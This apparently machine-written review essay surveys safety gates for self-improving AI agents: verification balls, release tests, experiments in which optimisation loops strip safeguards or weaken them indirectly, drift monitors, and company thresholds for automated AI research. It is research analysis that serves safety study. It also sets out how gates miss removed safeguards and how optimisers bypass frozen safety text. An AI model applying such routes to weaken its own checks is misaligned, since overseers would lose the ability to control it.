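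The peer-reviewed paper *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) proves a theorem that is unusual in giving a necessary and sufficient condition for preserving learnability. The argument for preserving learnability is reasonable, but a system that learns well can also learn to do harm, so safety would need a separate argument.

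### Scrivens's limit on classifying changes

Scrivens starts from the cost of checking. A system proposes one change after another to its own parameters, and a full safety check of each would be too expensive, so a cheap gate decides. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens makes two demands:

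Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞

The first requirement keeps total risk finite over an endless series of changes. The second rules out a gate that keeps risk finite only by rejecting almost every change.

Both demands are weaker than they may sound. The first allows a substantial risk even though the total of the δₙ is finite. For example, if δₙ = 1/(n+1)², the total is about 0.64, but if every proposed change were unsafe and the gate's errors were independent, the chance of never accepting one would be exactly one half. The second demand doesn't require safe changes to be useful, so a system could meet it by making harmless adjustments forever.

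Scrivens then considers gates that classify each change as safe or unsafe from some description of it. The paper assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, in the sense that unsafe changes can also turn up wherever safe ones do. Under further conditions, any such gate satisfies

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

To derive this bound, let L(x) be how many times more likely the description x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The true positive rate equals the average of L over unsafe changes, with rejected changes counted as zero. By Hölder's inequality, this average is at most C · δₙ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α and the constant C depends on the average of L^α over unsafe changes. The exponent α can be any number above 1 for which that average is finite. A gate that accepts very few unsafe changes must therefore also reject most safe ones.

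This bound alone does not show that the two demands conflict. Take δₙ = 1/n² and α = 2, which gives β = 1/2. The bound becomes C/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the bound would allow infinitely many accepted safe changes. In general, if δₙ falls like 1/nᵖ, the sum of the bounds is finite only when pβ > 1.

Scrivens's main theorem proves this validly, but it assumes more than overlap. It also assumes that the average of L^α is finite for some α greater than p/(p−1). The paper expresses this assumption as a finite Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. When p = 2, α must be above 2. With α = 3, for example, β is 2/3 and the bound is C/n^(4/3), which has a finite sum.

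A simple example shows that this matters. Suppose the description of a change is a number x between 0 and 1. Unsafe changes are spread evenly over the interval. Safe changes also cover the whole interval but cluster near 0, with density 1/(2√x). Let the gate accept the nth change if x is below 1/(n+1)². It then accepts unsafe changes with probability 1/(n+1)² and safe ones with probability 1/(n+1). The unsafe probabilities have a finite sum and the safe ones do not, so the gate meets both demands. This doesn't contradict the main theorem, because the average of L^α is finite here only when α is below 2.

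The example does contradict Scrivens's second impossibility theorem as stated. That theorem doesn't use Hölder's inequality and assumes only that the average is finite for some α above 1, which is true here for α = 1.5. The appendix relies on a "sufficiently large" α, which the theorem's wording doesn't guarantee. An extension to cases where the distributions of safe and unsafe changes shift over time, as they probably would in a self-improving system, also contains a slip. The paper requires p > α, but pβ > 1 gives p > α/(α−1).

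A designer can avoid the impossibility by reducing risk more slowly, even when the main assumption holds for every α, as it does for two bell curves of equal width. If δₙ falls like 1/(n ln² n), its sum is finite, but the best possible classifier for these curves still accepts infinitely many safe changes. Scrivens acknowledges that such schedules may escape the theorem but argues that they matter little in practice. Since designers can choose the schedule, though, the paper's claim that safety gates "should be built on verification, not classification" needs other support.

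Scrivens draws that support from a classifier's performance over a limited number of steps. If the two bell curves are one standard deviation apart and the allowed δₙ add up to 1 over a million changes, the TPRₙ can add up to at most about 87, whatever the schedule. That sum is the expected number of acceptances if all million changes were safe. The limit is serious, but it depends on the bell curves. With the distributions in the example above, the same calculation gives 1,000.

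### Accepting only changes inside a ball

Scrivens's alternative starts from a version of the system with parameters θ₀ that has passed the full safety check with some room to spare. Call this safety margin m (not the sample size in the Two-Gate rule). The gate also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how fast behaviour can change as the parameters change. It then accepts new parameters θ only if they lie inside a ball around the starting point:

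‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = m/L

In one experiment, a simulated robot with a 240-parameter controller drove around obstacles on 100 test routes and always stayed at least 0.326 units clear of them. Scrivens estimated that moving the parameters by a distance x would shift the robot's path by at most 44.57x. By that estimate, a change smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, could not cause a collision on those routes. The gate only measures how far the parameters move, so it needs little computation and does not have to assess what the changed robot can do.

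The argument holds only if behaviour changes smoothly with the parameters, L is large enough for every possible change inside the ball, and the first safety check is correct. Even then, it covers only the situations in that check. For robot controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates L mathematically. Elsewhere, L is often estimated by trying random changes and multiplying the largest effect by a safety factor. This is only an estimate because the trials may have missed the worst direction.

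Scrivens presents the ball as an escape from a limit on classifiers. The ball escapes because it contains no unsafe changes, so the overlap assumption fails there. Scrivens also writes that the limit applies to "any binary decision rule", which includes a test of whether a change lies inside a ball, and a classifier given the distance from θ₀ could apply the same threshold. The advantage therefore comes from having established beforehand that a region is safe, and verification is one way to do that.

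The ball accepts only very small changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifier-based gates on the 240-parameter robot. None met the two demands, according to the paper, though 200 or 500 steps cannot show whether an infinite sum is finite. One network classified all its training examples correctly, yet its δₙ added up to 52 over 200 steps. Scrivens tested these classifiers on random changes with a typical size of 0.01 per parameter, of which about 19 percent were safe. The ball was tested on 500 changes about thirty times smaller. It accepted all of them and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. When Scrivens gave the ball changes of the larger size, it accepted none.

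A single ball also limits how far the system can move from its starting point. The system can make safe changes inside the ball forever, which satisfies the requirement that ΣTPRₙ be infinite, and still never leave it. Scrivens uses "ball chaining" to let the system go further. When the system reaches the edge of one ball, it runs the full safety check on its new version and draws another ball around that version. This makes larger changes possible, but the system must repeat the demanding check for every new ball.

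### The Reacher and Qwen tests

Scrivens tested chaining on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The arm's controller had 496 parameters, and "safe" meant an average reward of at least −20. Over ten balls of 40 steps each, the average reward rose by 4.31 across five runs, and the gate accepted no unsafe change. The safety margin grew as the arm improved, as expected when safety is defined as a minimum level of performance.

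A harder test added obstacles to the arm's workspace. Reward rose by 3.21 on average, and four of the five runs had no unsafe acceptances. In the fifth run, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. This could not have happened if the ball's assumptions had held, so at least one of them failed, most likely the estimated value of L. In a run that Scrivens describes as representative, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 as the arm moved closer to the obstacles. The balls shrank as the margin fell, and reward stopped rising over the last five balls.

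The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens trained it with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 1.26 million. Of 200 training steps, 158 (79 percent) stayed inside the current ball and went ahead without a safety check. The other 42 each triggered a check of the model's responses to ten adversarial prompts. All 42 checks passed and the ball moved each time, so the gate blocked no steps.

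The paper reports "zero detected safety violations" for this run, based on 42 rounds of ten prompts. For the 158 steps inside the balls, the claim of safety depends on an estimated L. Scrivens acknowledges this and says the experiment tests the mechanism, not whether ten prompts adequately measure safety.

A stricter version used 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The ball accepted a similar share of steps, 151 of 200, but 20 of the 49 safety checks failed, and the final model scored 0.98, which counted as unsafe. The similar acceptance rate is stronger evidence that the distance test responds very little to the check's results than that the mechanism works with any safety check, which Scrivens takes it to confirm. If the final model was unsafe, either training continued from a version that had failed its check or the ball let an unsafe change through.

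The smoothness argument is also a problem when applied to a set of prompts, because a pass rate moves in jumps of one prompt and a tiny change in the weights can flip a response that barely passed or failed. Scrivens's mathematical bounds for language models limit how far the model's numerical outputs can move, not the pass rate. The size of the margin is also doubtful. The ball's radius came from dividing a margin of 1.0 by an L of 90.59. If that margin is on the same scale as the score, and 0.98 already counts as unsafe, the margin should have been no more than 0.02 and the radius at least fifty times smaller.

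Calculated bounds would be more reliable than estimated ones, but by Scrivens's figures they would allow a model the size of Qwen-7B only about two training steps per ball. The research repository Zenodo lists the paper on these experiments as a preprint by an independent researcher, and neither of Scrivens's two papers appears to have been peer reviewed.

### Limits on reach

The capacity cap closes development routes by restricting the families of models a system can choose from, and the ball does so by restricting how far the system's parameters can move between safety checks. Neither limit requires anyone to judge how capable the system is overall. Their guarantees hold only if the assumptions of the mathematical model are met. The Two-Gate rule requires examples to keep coming independently from one fixed source, but a system that acts in the world can change the data it later receives.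 The ball requires a valid smoothness constant and a complete list of situations to check.

Such limits can also block many safe changes. In a test on GPT-2, an older language model, Scrivens counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. Staying inside the ball may be enough for safety by this definition, but it isn't necessary.

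A limit on reach also covers only the parts of the system that it measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved without changing its language model's weights. Every edit would have passed a gate that only kept those weights inside a ball, because the weights never moved. Wang and colleagues warn of a related problem with their cap, which is that separate limits on a system's architecture and its features do not limit the two in combination. They leave open how to calculate a usable bound for a system that also has tools.

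## Release tests for agents that edit themselves

Many self-improving agents leave their language model unchanged and rewrite its harness, meaning the prompts, notes, tools and rules around it. The mathematical limits on reach do not yet give a usable bound for such edits, so developers rely on tests. The simplest tests, like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, mainly score the agent on tasks. More recent designs add conditions about safeguards, approval and records, and developers can check some of these conditions without measuring what the agent can do.

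### Writing the test before the feature

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes Antahkarana, an open-source runtime (the software that runs an agent and carries out its actions). Before adding a capability, the developer writes automated tests for it. The tests check a claim that a measurement could disprove, and a program returns pass or fail without a reviewer's interpretation. The developer also reruns all earlier tests on every change, so that a new feature can't break an old guarantee unnoticed. An agent that later proposes changes to itself has had no part in choosing these tests.

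Every release must also preserve six rules, which Soni calls standing invariants:

- An action can reach the outside world by only one path, through a control component that issues a token for that specific action.
- The agent may make its own policy stricter, but only a person may approve a change that makes it looser.
- The runtime records every decision, by a model or a person, in a log that reveals tampering.
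- The control component works with digital fingerprints of content instead of the content itself.
- A feature that is switched off adds no cost.
- The tests for a feature exist before its code.

Soni considers the first two the most important for self-improvement. The paper's abstract mentions seven gates, but its results cover six, G7 to G12. Each gate is meant to make the next one safe to build, and it fails if there is a single counterexample to its claim.

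| Gate | Claim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Developers can reconstruct any past decision from the logs and restore an earlier baseline in under a second | Passed all 20 cases |
| G8 | Instructions planted by an attacker never cause a real action | Blocked 432 of 432 attacks |
| G9 | Learning from feedback beats the default settings and never loosens them | Missed detections fell from 50–67 percent to zero, with no false alarms |
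| G10 | A supervisor can stop any agent within one time step, and drift shared by many agents shows up as one event | No actions after a stop |
| G11 | Each customer's data stay separate, and the audit log reveals edits | One customer's key could not decrypt another's data |
| G12 | No action bypasses the control component, and the runtime adopts one change it proposed itself | No bypass in 291 states, and one stricter rule adopted |

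For G12, Soni wrote a simplified model of the control logic with 291 reachable states, and a program checked every one. To test whether the program could detect violations, Soni also gave it three deliberately broken models. It found a violation in each, and the shortest routes to them took four, five and eight steps.

This check covers the logic that issues tokens but not the learned component that scores each action's risk. If that component gives a harmful action a low score, the control component can issue a valid token and the action goes ahead without breaking any rule the program checked. For G8, zero successes in 432 attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.7 percent even if the attacks were a random sample of those an agent will face, and real attackers look for attacks that work. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests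 and plans to invite outside attacks.

### Letting an agent tighten its own rules

In G12, the agent can propose changes only to policy rules, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. The format for proposals has no term for the code that evaluates them, so the agent cannot express an edit to its own test. This protects the test better than an instruction to leave it alone, provided the software matches its specification, which Soni has not fully verified.

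A separate program compares the old and new rules to decide whether a change is stricter, without relying on the agent's description of it. The runtime also rejects a proposal if its measured effect differs from the predicted one. In a demonstration, the runtime proposed notifying someone at a risk score of 0.59 instead of 0.80. The change passed the tests and took effect automatically, but raising the threshold would have required a person's approval.

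Deciding whether a rule is stricter doesn't require judging how capable the agent is. But a stricter rule is not always safer. For example, an agent that blocks all outgoing messages to prevent data leaks may also block its own warnings to staff.

A later release lets the agent improve its performance on tasks, and the gate for that release does require a score. It accepts a change only if accuracy rises on externally checked answers and the change withstands simulated attacks. The agent must not be able to edit the criteria, the tests must be current, and the developer must be able to undo the change in one step. In one run, a small model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20 to 70 percent. The gate rejected a change that only inflated the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. These rejections don't show whether the gate would reject a change that improves accuracy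 but removes a safeguard the tests don't cover.

### How one safeguard can hide the loss of another

So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, a preprint, studied this problem directly. One of their two test environments was AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where an assistant keeps notes of login details for several people. The harm they measured was the assistant using another person's account. Its harness contained four safeguards:

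- Owner label: every note starts with the name of the person it belongs to.
- Credential check: the assistant uses a noted login only if it matches the requester's own.
- Account check: after logging in, the assistant confirms that the account is the requester's.
- Caution rule: the assistant may use only the requester's logins.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either the owner label or the credential check alone kept misuse at or below 5 percent, the level that So and colleagues treat as protected. If an edit deletes the owner label, the credential check still keeps misuse low, so a test finds almost no new harm and the gate decides on task success alone. So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked".

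In tests of old and new harnesses on the same tasks, deletions that left the harness protected caused new misuse in 1.6 percent of cases, compared with 42.2 percent for deletions that left it unprotected. A gate that checked four trap tasks, in which the notes contain someone else's login, would detect new misuse at the lower rate only about 6 percent of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.016)⁴ ≈ 0.06.

To measure what a masked deletion removes, So and colleagues define the margin of a set of safeguards T as the smallest number of further deletions that would leave it unprotected:

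m(T) = min{ |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }

Here T′ is what remains after the deletions and h(T′) is its rate of harm. The original harness has a margin of 2, because deleting both the owner label and the credential check raises misuse above 5 percent. Deleting only the owner label reduces the margin to 1 without visibly increasing harm. A developer has to remove the new harness's remaining safeguards and test what is left to detect this loss, because testing the harness as a whole will not reveal it.

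### Ten gate rules compared

The second environment, OpsSim, simulates an operations service in which an agent clears out old entries and may delete one that is still in use. Its four safeguards are instructions to stay within the request, ask an entry's owner before deleting it, limit the use of administrator rights, and do a trial run before a bulk deletion. In each environment, So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards.

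They then ran 411 self-improvement loops. In 393 of these, 78 in AppWorld and 315 in OpsSim, each round proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard and the gate decided whether to accept. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely to make it cheaper to run. Most loops lasted eight rounds. The gate usually compared the old and new harnesses on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. There were ten gate rules:

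- Greedy accepts an edit if the new harness solves more tasks.
- Split-half requires it to do no worse on either half of the tasks and better on at least one.
- Paired requires a statistically significant improvement on the same tasks.
- Veto adds to the greedy rule a check for new harm. One version checks a fifth of the trap tasks in the batch and another checks them all.
- Audit veto adds 120 extra runs on trap tasks to the greedy rule, and requires harm of at most 5 percent and no new harm.
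- Margin-aware adds to the greedy rule a requirement that the harness stay protected when any one safeguard is removed.
- Read-only uses the greedy rule but first restores any safety text the edit changed.
- Asymmetric uses the paired test for edits labelled as weakening a safeguard and the greedy rule for the rest.
- Intersection-union adds a statistical limit on extra harm to the paired test.

The table gives results for five rules in AppWorld, with six loops each. So and colleagues also ran the final harnesses with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, as might happen if a company switched to a cheaper model.

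| Gate rule | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Veto, all trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Audit veto | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Margin-aware | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Split-half lost protection in two of its six loops, and the veto that checked only a fifth of the trap tasks lost it in all three.

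The audit veto worked as written, and no harness became unprotected with DeepSeek. But with the same harnesses, Qwen3-30B misused accounts in about a fifth of runs. Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, relied mainly on the owner label, so other safeguards could not replace that label as they could for DeepSeek. In one loop under the stricter veto, the gate accepted three deletions in a row. With the final harness, DeepSeek misused accounts in 2.5 percent of runs and Qwen3-30B in 57.5 percent. Neither model misused accounts with the original harness.

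This harm occurs only if someone reuses a harness with another model without testing it again, which So and colleagues assume happens but do not estimate how often. Qwen3-30B is also an extreme case, because it solved only about 5 percent of ordinary AppWorld tasks. With two more capable models, harnesses from the looser gates that were still protected with DeepSeek caused only 2.5 percentage points more misuse than those from the paired gate.

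### When a larger test removes more safeguards

The paired rule did well in AppWorld because deleting a safeguard there barely affected task success. The greedy rule accepted 48 percent of the proposed deletions, mostly because of random variation in scores, while the paired rule accepted 4 percent. But according to a projection by So and colleagues, the chance of a paired loop losing protection would still rise from 0.3 percent after eight rounds to 19 percent after 64 and 77 percent after 200.

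A significance test offers much less protection when a safeguard lowers task success. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per task, so it often ran out if it stopped to ask permission. DeepSeek solved 30 percent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100 percent with none. The paired gate lost protection in seven of 12 loops, compared with 11 of 12 for greedy. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the paired gate lost protection in all six loops. The test correctly detected real improvements, but it measured only task success.

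Using more tasks makes this problem worse. In another set of loops, So and colleagues made the simulated owner sometimes fail to reply, so they could control how many tasks the agent lost by asking first. When the agent lost 15 percent of tasks this way, the paired gate kept all six harnesses protected with batches of 20 tasks but none with batches of 40.

The paired test counts only tasks on which the two harnesses get different results. If the new harness wins all of these, it needs at least five to pass at the 5 percent level, because a fair coin has a 1/32 chance (about 3 percent) of winning five in a row and a 1/16 chance (about 6 percent) of winning four. If removing the safeguard changes the result on 15 percent of tasks, a batch of 20 contains about three such tasks on average and a batch of 40 contains about six. The larger batch therefore usually provides enough evidence to delete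 the safeguard.

Before running the loops, So and colleagues predicted this pattern. They also tried batches of 120 tasks, and five of those six loops lost protection when the safeguard caused only about 3 percent of tasks to fail. That result is less reliable because the batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. If the test had counted each task only once, it would have rejected four of the ten deletions it accepted across the 120-task loops.

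### Making safety text read-only

In the four read-only loops, a model could rewrite anything in the harness, but the program restored the original safety text before each test, so all four final harnesses kept it. They solved 72.5 percent of ordinary tasks on average, the best result of any rule in the loops with free rewriting. The original harness solved 40 percent. The misuse rate was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9 percent with Qwen3-30B. Under the greedy rule, all three comparable loops weakened the safety text.

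In OpsSim with three steps, So and colleagues froze only the rule about asking the owner. All six loops stayed protected, even though they deleted other safeguards, and the final harnesses solved 94.6 percent of ordinary tasks. The margin-aware gate also kept all six protected, but it preserved three safeguards and its harnesses solved only 64.6 percent. Freezing one rule therefore protected as many loops with much better performance on ordinary tasks, but it required knowing which rule mattered.

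Freezing part of a harness's text also does not keep the agent's behaviour fixed. One of the four read-only harnesses gained a tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". A similar problem appeared when So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, three times without freezing anything. All three final harnesses kept the login rules word for word, but two changed the template for notes so that it told the assistant to use the stored logins. Neither change caused misuse with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, one caused misuse in two of 40 runs and the other in five of 40, compared with none of 80 for the original harness. This is route substitution on a small scale, since an optimiser that leaves a safeguard's wording intact can still weaken it by changing something else.

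These rates do not show how often deployed agents lose safeguards, because most of the loops proposed a deletion in every round. Each environment also had only one kind of harm. In other tests, capable models often avoided harm without written rules, so losing those rules would matter less until someone switched models.

### Measuring drift, or asking a person

Another approach is to stop a system when its behaviour moves too far from where it started. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of change into a Goal Drift Index. Changes in meaning have the largest weight (0.38), followed by changes in the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), their structure (0.21) and their vocabulary (0.12). A run stops if the index exceeds a threshold (0.44 in the experiment), if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or if a cycle satisfies none of its safety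 constraints.

The researchers set the thresholds using 18 tasks and three improvement cycles, then ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. They report these results:

| Kind of task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

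The truthfulness results show why a drift threshold is not enough by itself. Average drift stayed below 0.44, but the system broke its constraints 170 times, most often by making things up. Three cycles are also a weak basis for a threshold that has to work for 20 cycles. The system repeated the cycles separately for each task, so the experiment seems closer to revising answers than to making lasting changes to an agent.

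The paper also contradicts itself in places. It gives the number of calibration tasks as both six and 18. It also says that 173 of 189 tasks converged, but gives this as 27.5 percent in one passage and 91.5 percent in another. The correct percentage for those counts is 91.5.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026), posted on Preprints.org without peer review, relies less on thresholds. In each of seven cycles, an AI coding agent looked for at most one fault in the checks and records around it. If it found one, it wrote down a proposed fix and how the fix could fail, then built and tested the fix in isolation. The experiment's formal rule was:

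adopt the change only if Q = 1 and A = 1

Q is 1 if the change passes every automated check, and A is 1 if a person approves it. The change must pass these checks to be permitted, but passing alone is not enough.

Four cycles led to approved changes, one failed, and two turned up nothing worth changing. The approved changes were all checks, including one that compared the agent's reports of its own resource use and side effects with the files it had produced. The third cycle failed because the integrity rules treated some files as fixed when they were supposed to change. The experimenter kept the failed version in the records, revised the rules for future cycles and resumed from the last approved version. This illustrates why someone other than the agent under test needs the authority to correct a faulty test.

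The experiment had no common performance score, so changes did not pass or fail based on a capability assessment. But one person designed the rules, ran the experiment and approved every change, and the agent helped create the tests. The seven cycles show that the procedure can run, record a failure and stop without producing a false report of improvement. They don't show how well it would catch a harmful change, especially if the reviewer had hundreds of changes to approve or reject.

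### Gates that watch the wrong layer

Gong and colleagues group the controls for self-improving systems into "modification boundaries, independent verification and authorization, provenance, and recovery". These controls limit what the agent can edit, require someone else to check and approve its edits, record where each version came from, and make it possible to undo changes. Verification and authorisation are separate steps. A test provides evidence about an edit, and someone with authority then decides whether to admit it.

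In the single-author preprint *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) objects that such controls fail if they cover only the parts easiest to inspect. Tallam divides an agent into five layers: the original training, later training for safety and helpfulness, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and changes to its weights while in use. A reviewer can easily compare two versions of a written description, but it is harder to tell how a stored memory will affect later decisions, and harder still to interpret a change in weights. Tallam therefore argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing.

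To test whether undoing a visible edit is enough, Tallam changed an agent's description from cautious to decisive and let it build up memories. A second model then scored how decisive its answers were on five difficult tasks. The average was 2.0 for the original agent and 7.0 after the edit and the new memories. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, it fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was:

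(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A larger pilot used two models, ten tasks and 240 responses, and compared the text directly instead of asking a model to score it. The restored agents' answers were on average 78 and 80 percent as far in meaning from the original as the answers of the edited agents with memories. But the pilot had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. Tallam acknowledges that the difference might therefore come from adding any extra text to the prompt rather than from lasting effects of the edit.

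Tallam's objection is persuasive even though this evidence is weak. In the AppWorld experiment, the gates monitored the harness, but the harm came from replacing the underlying model. A complete log of harness edits would not have revealed the danger, but a rule requiring new tests after every model change could have.

### Which criteria measure performance

All of these gates apply to every edit an agent proposes, so no one has to assess capability to decide which edits they cover. The opening conditions differ:

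| Criterion | What an inspector checks | Does it measure performance or behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed in advance | The tests predate the edit and have not changed | No, but the tests themselves usually do |
| Protected tests and safety text | The agent has no permission to edit them | No |
| Independent verification | Someone other than the agent or its developer ran the tests | No, but the tests themselves usually do |
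| Separate approval | An authorised person approved the edit | No |
| Traceable lineage | Records link each version to its parent and the evidence for it | No |
| Rollback | The developer can restore an earlier version | No, unless the inspector also checks that behaviour returned to normal |
| Better task score | The new version outperforms the old one | Yes |
| Harm audit or margin test | Harm stays below a limit, with or without some safeguards | Yes |
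| Drift limit | Outputs stay close enough to an earlier version | Yes |

The criteria marked "no" are readiness controls. They can stop an agent from adopting its own edits as long as it cannot bypass them, but choosing good ones may still require measurement. In OpsSim, So and colleagues knew which rule to freeze because they had measured harm for every combination of safeguards. The gate could then protect that rule without further measurement. But their results show that the choice can become outdated when the model changes, because a different model may depend on a different safeguard.

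## Company thresholds for automated AI research

The tests for self-editing agents apply to one edit at a time. The largest AI companies also have rules for a bigger step, in which their models take over much of the work of building new models. Most of these rules are capability triggers, which let development continue by default and add obligations once a capability assessment reaches a set level. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned in its first framework in 2023 that a model able to improve itself could gain abilities too quickly for people to anticipate or react to them.

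### How three companies define the threshold

The table covers the parts of each company's framework that concern AI research. It uses the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

| Framework | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress | The company must address the risk in its Risk Reports |
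| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, "High" level | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Development stops until the company has defined adequate safeguards |
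| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, acceleration level | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case for external release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation level | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with tighter security |

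Some of these thresholds compare a model with a person or a team. A company can test for them before it uses the model in its own work, by giving the model research tasks and comparing its results with those of human researchers. The other thresholds compare the pace of progress with an earlier pace, so the company can detect them only after its researchers have used the model for some time. In its framework, OpenAI marks this difference by calling the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the faster generations a lagging one.

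The thresholds also differ in how much acceleration they require. A company whose models doubled its pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold increase in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so its staff have to decide what counts.

Only OpenAI's Critical level requires development to stop. Even at that level, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Crossing Anthropic's threshold mainly changes how the company has to argue that the risk is low. It can no longer argue that its models speed up research too little to pose much risk, and has to argue instead that its safeguards keep the risk low.

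### What Anthropic changed about pausing

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back more capable models until it had safeguards to match, and to pause development if it didn't. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that pledge, saying Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models.

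Anthropic argued for the change by saying that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. That is a reasonable concern about pausing alone, but the new condition is hardest to meet in a close race, when a company has the strongest incentive to cut corners. It also adds a second capability assessment, because Anthropic must compare its models with those of its rivals, including models those rivals have not released, to decide whether it has a significant lead.

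Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which are tiers of required protection, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the promised detailed definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete noted that these omitted the "warning sign evaluations" in the original commitment. A company that writes its own threshold can change it as its models get closer to it, and outsiders can do little more than notice the change.

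### The doubling test during 2026

Among other criticisms of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But METR agreed, on other grounds, that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's own evaluations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those domains.

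In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

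In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a technical report published with the model), Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. METR's figure in November was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference from the Haiku card to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models. The three figures come from different sets of models, so the differences between them don't show that research sped up by that much in a few weeks.

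A few days before METR published, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company can face legal claims if it omits an important risk from such a filing, so Anthropic had a reason to be cautious. The wording is also not an admission that Anthropic had met the definition.

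Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Based on her reading of her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's McCandlish, who is responsible for applying the policy, promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against it, according to ETV Bharat. Within about six weeks, informed people had described the threshold as not reached, possibly about to be reached, and already crossed.

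### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop further speedup. This work was separate from the employee-like access for outside evaluators that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October.

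Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, and records of computing power used in different areas. It also shared headcounts, internal surveys, the amount of code staff wrote, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that models had done on their own. METR interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and two of its researchers spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the project. METR saw far more than an outsider normally could, but it depended on Anthropic for its data and some of the analysis.

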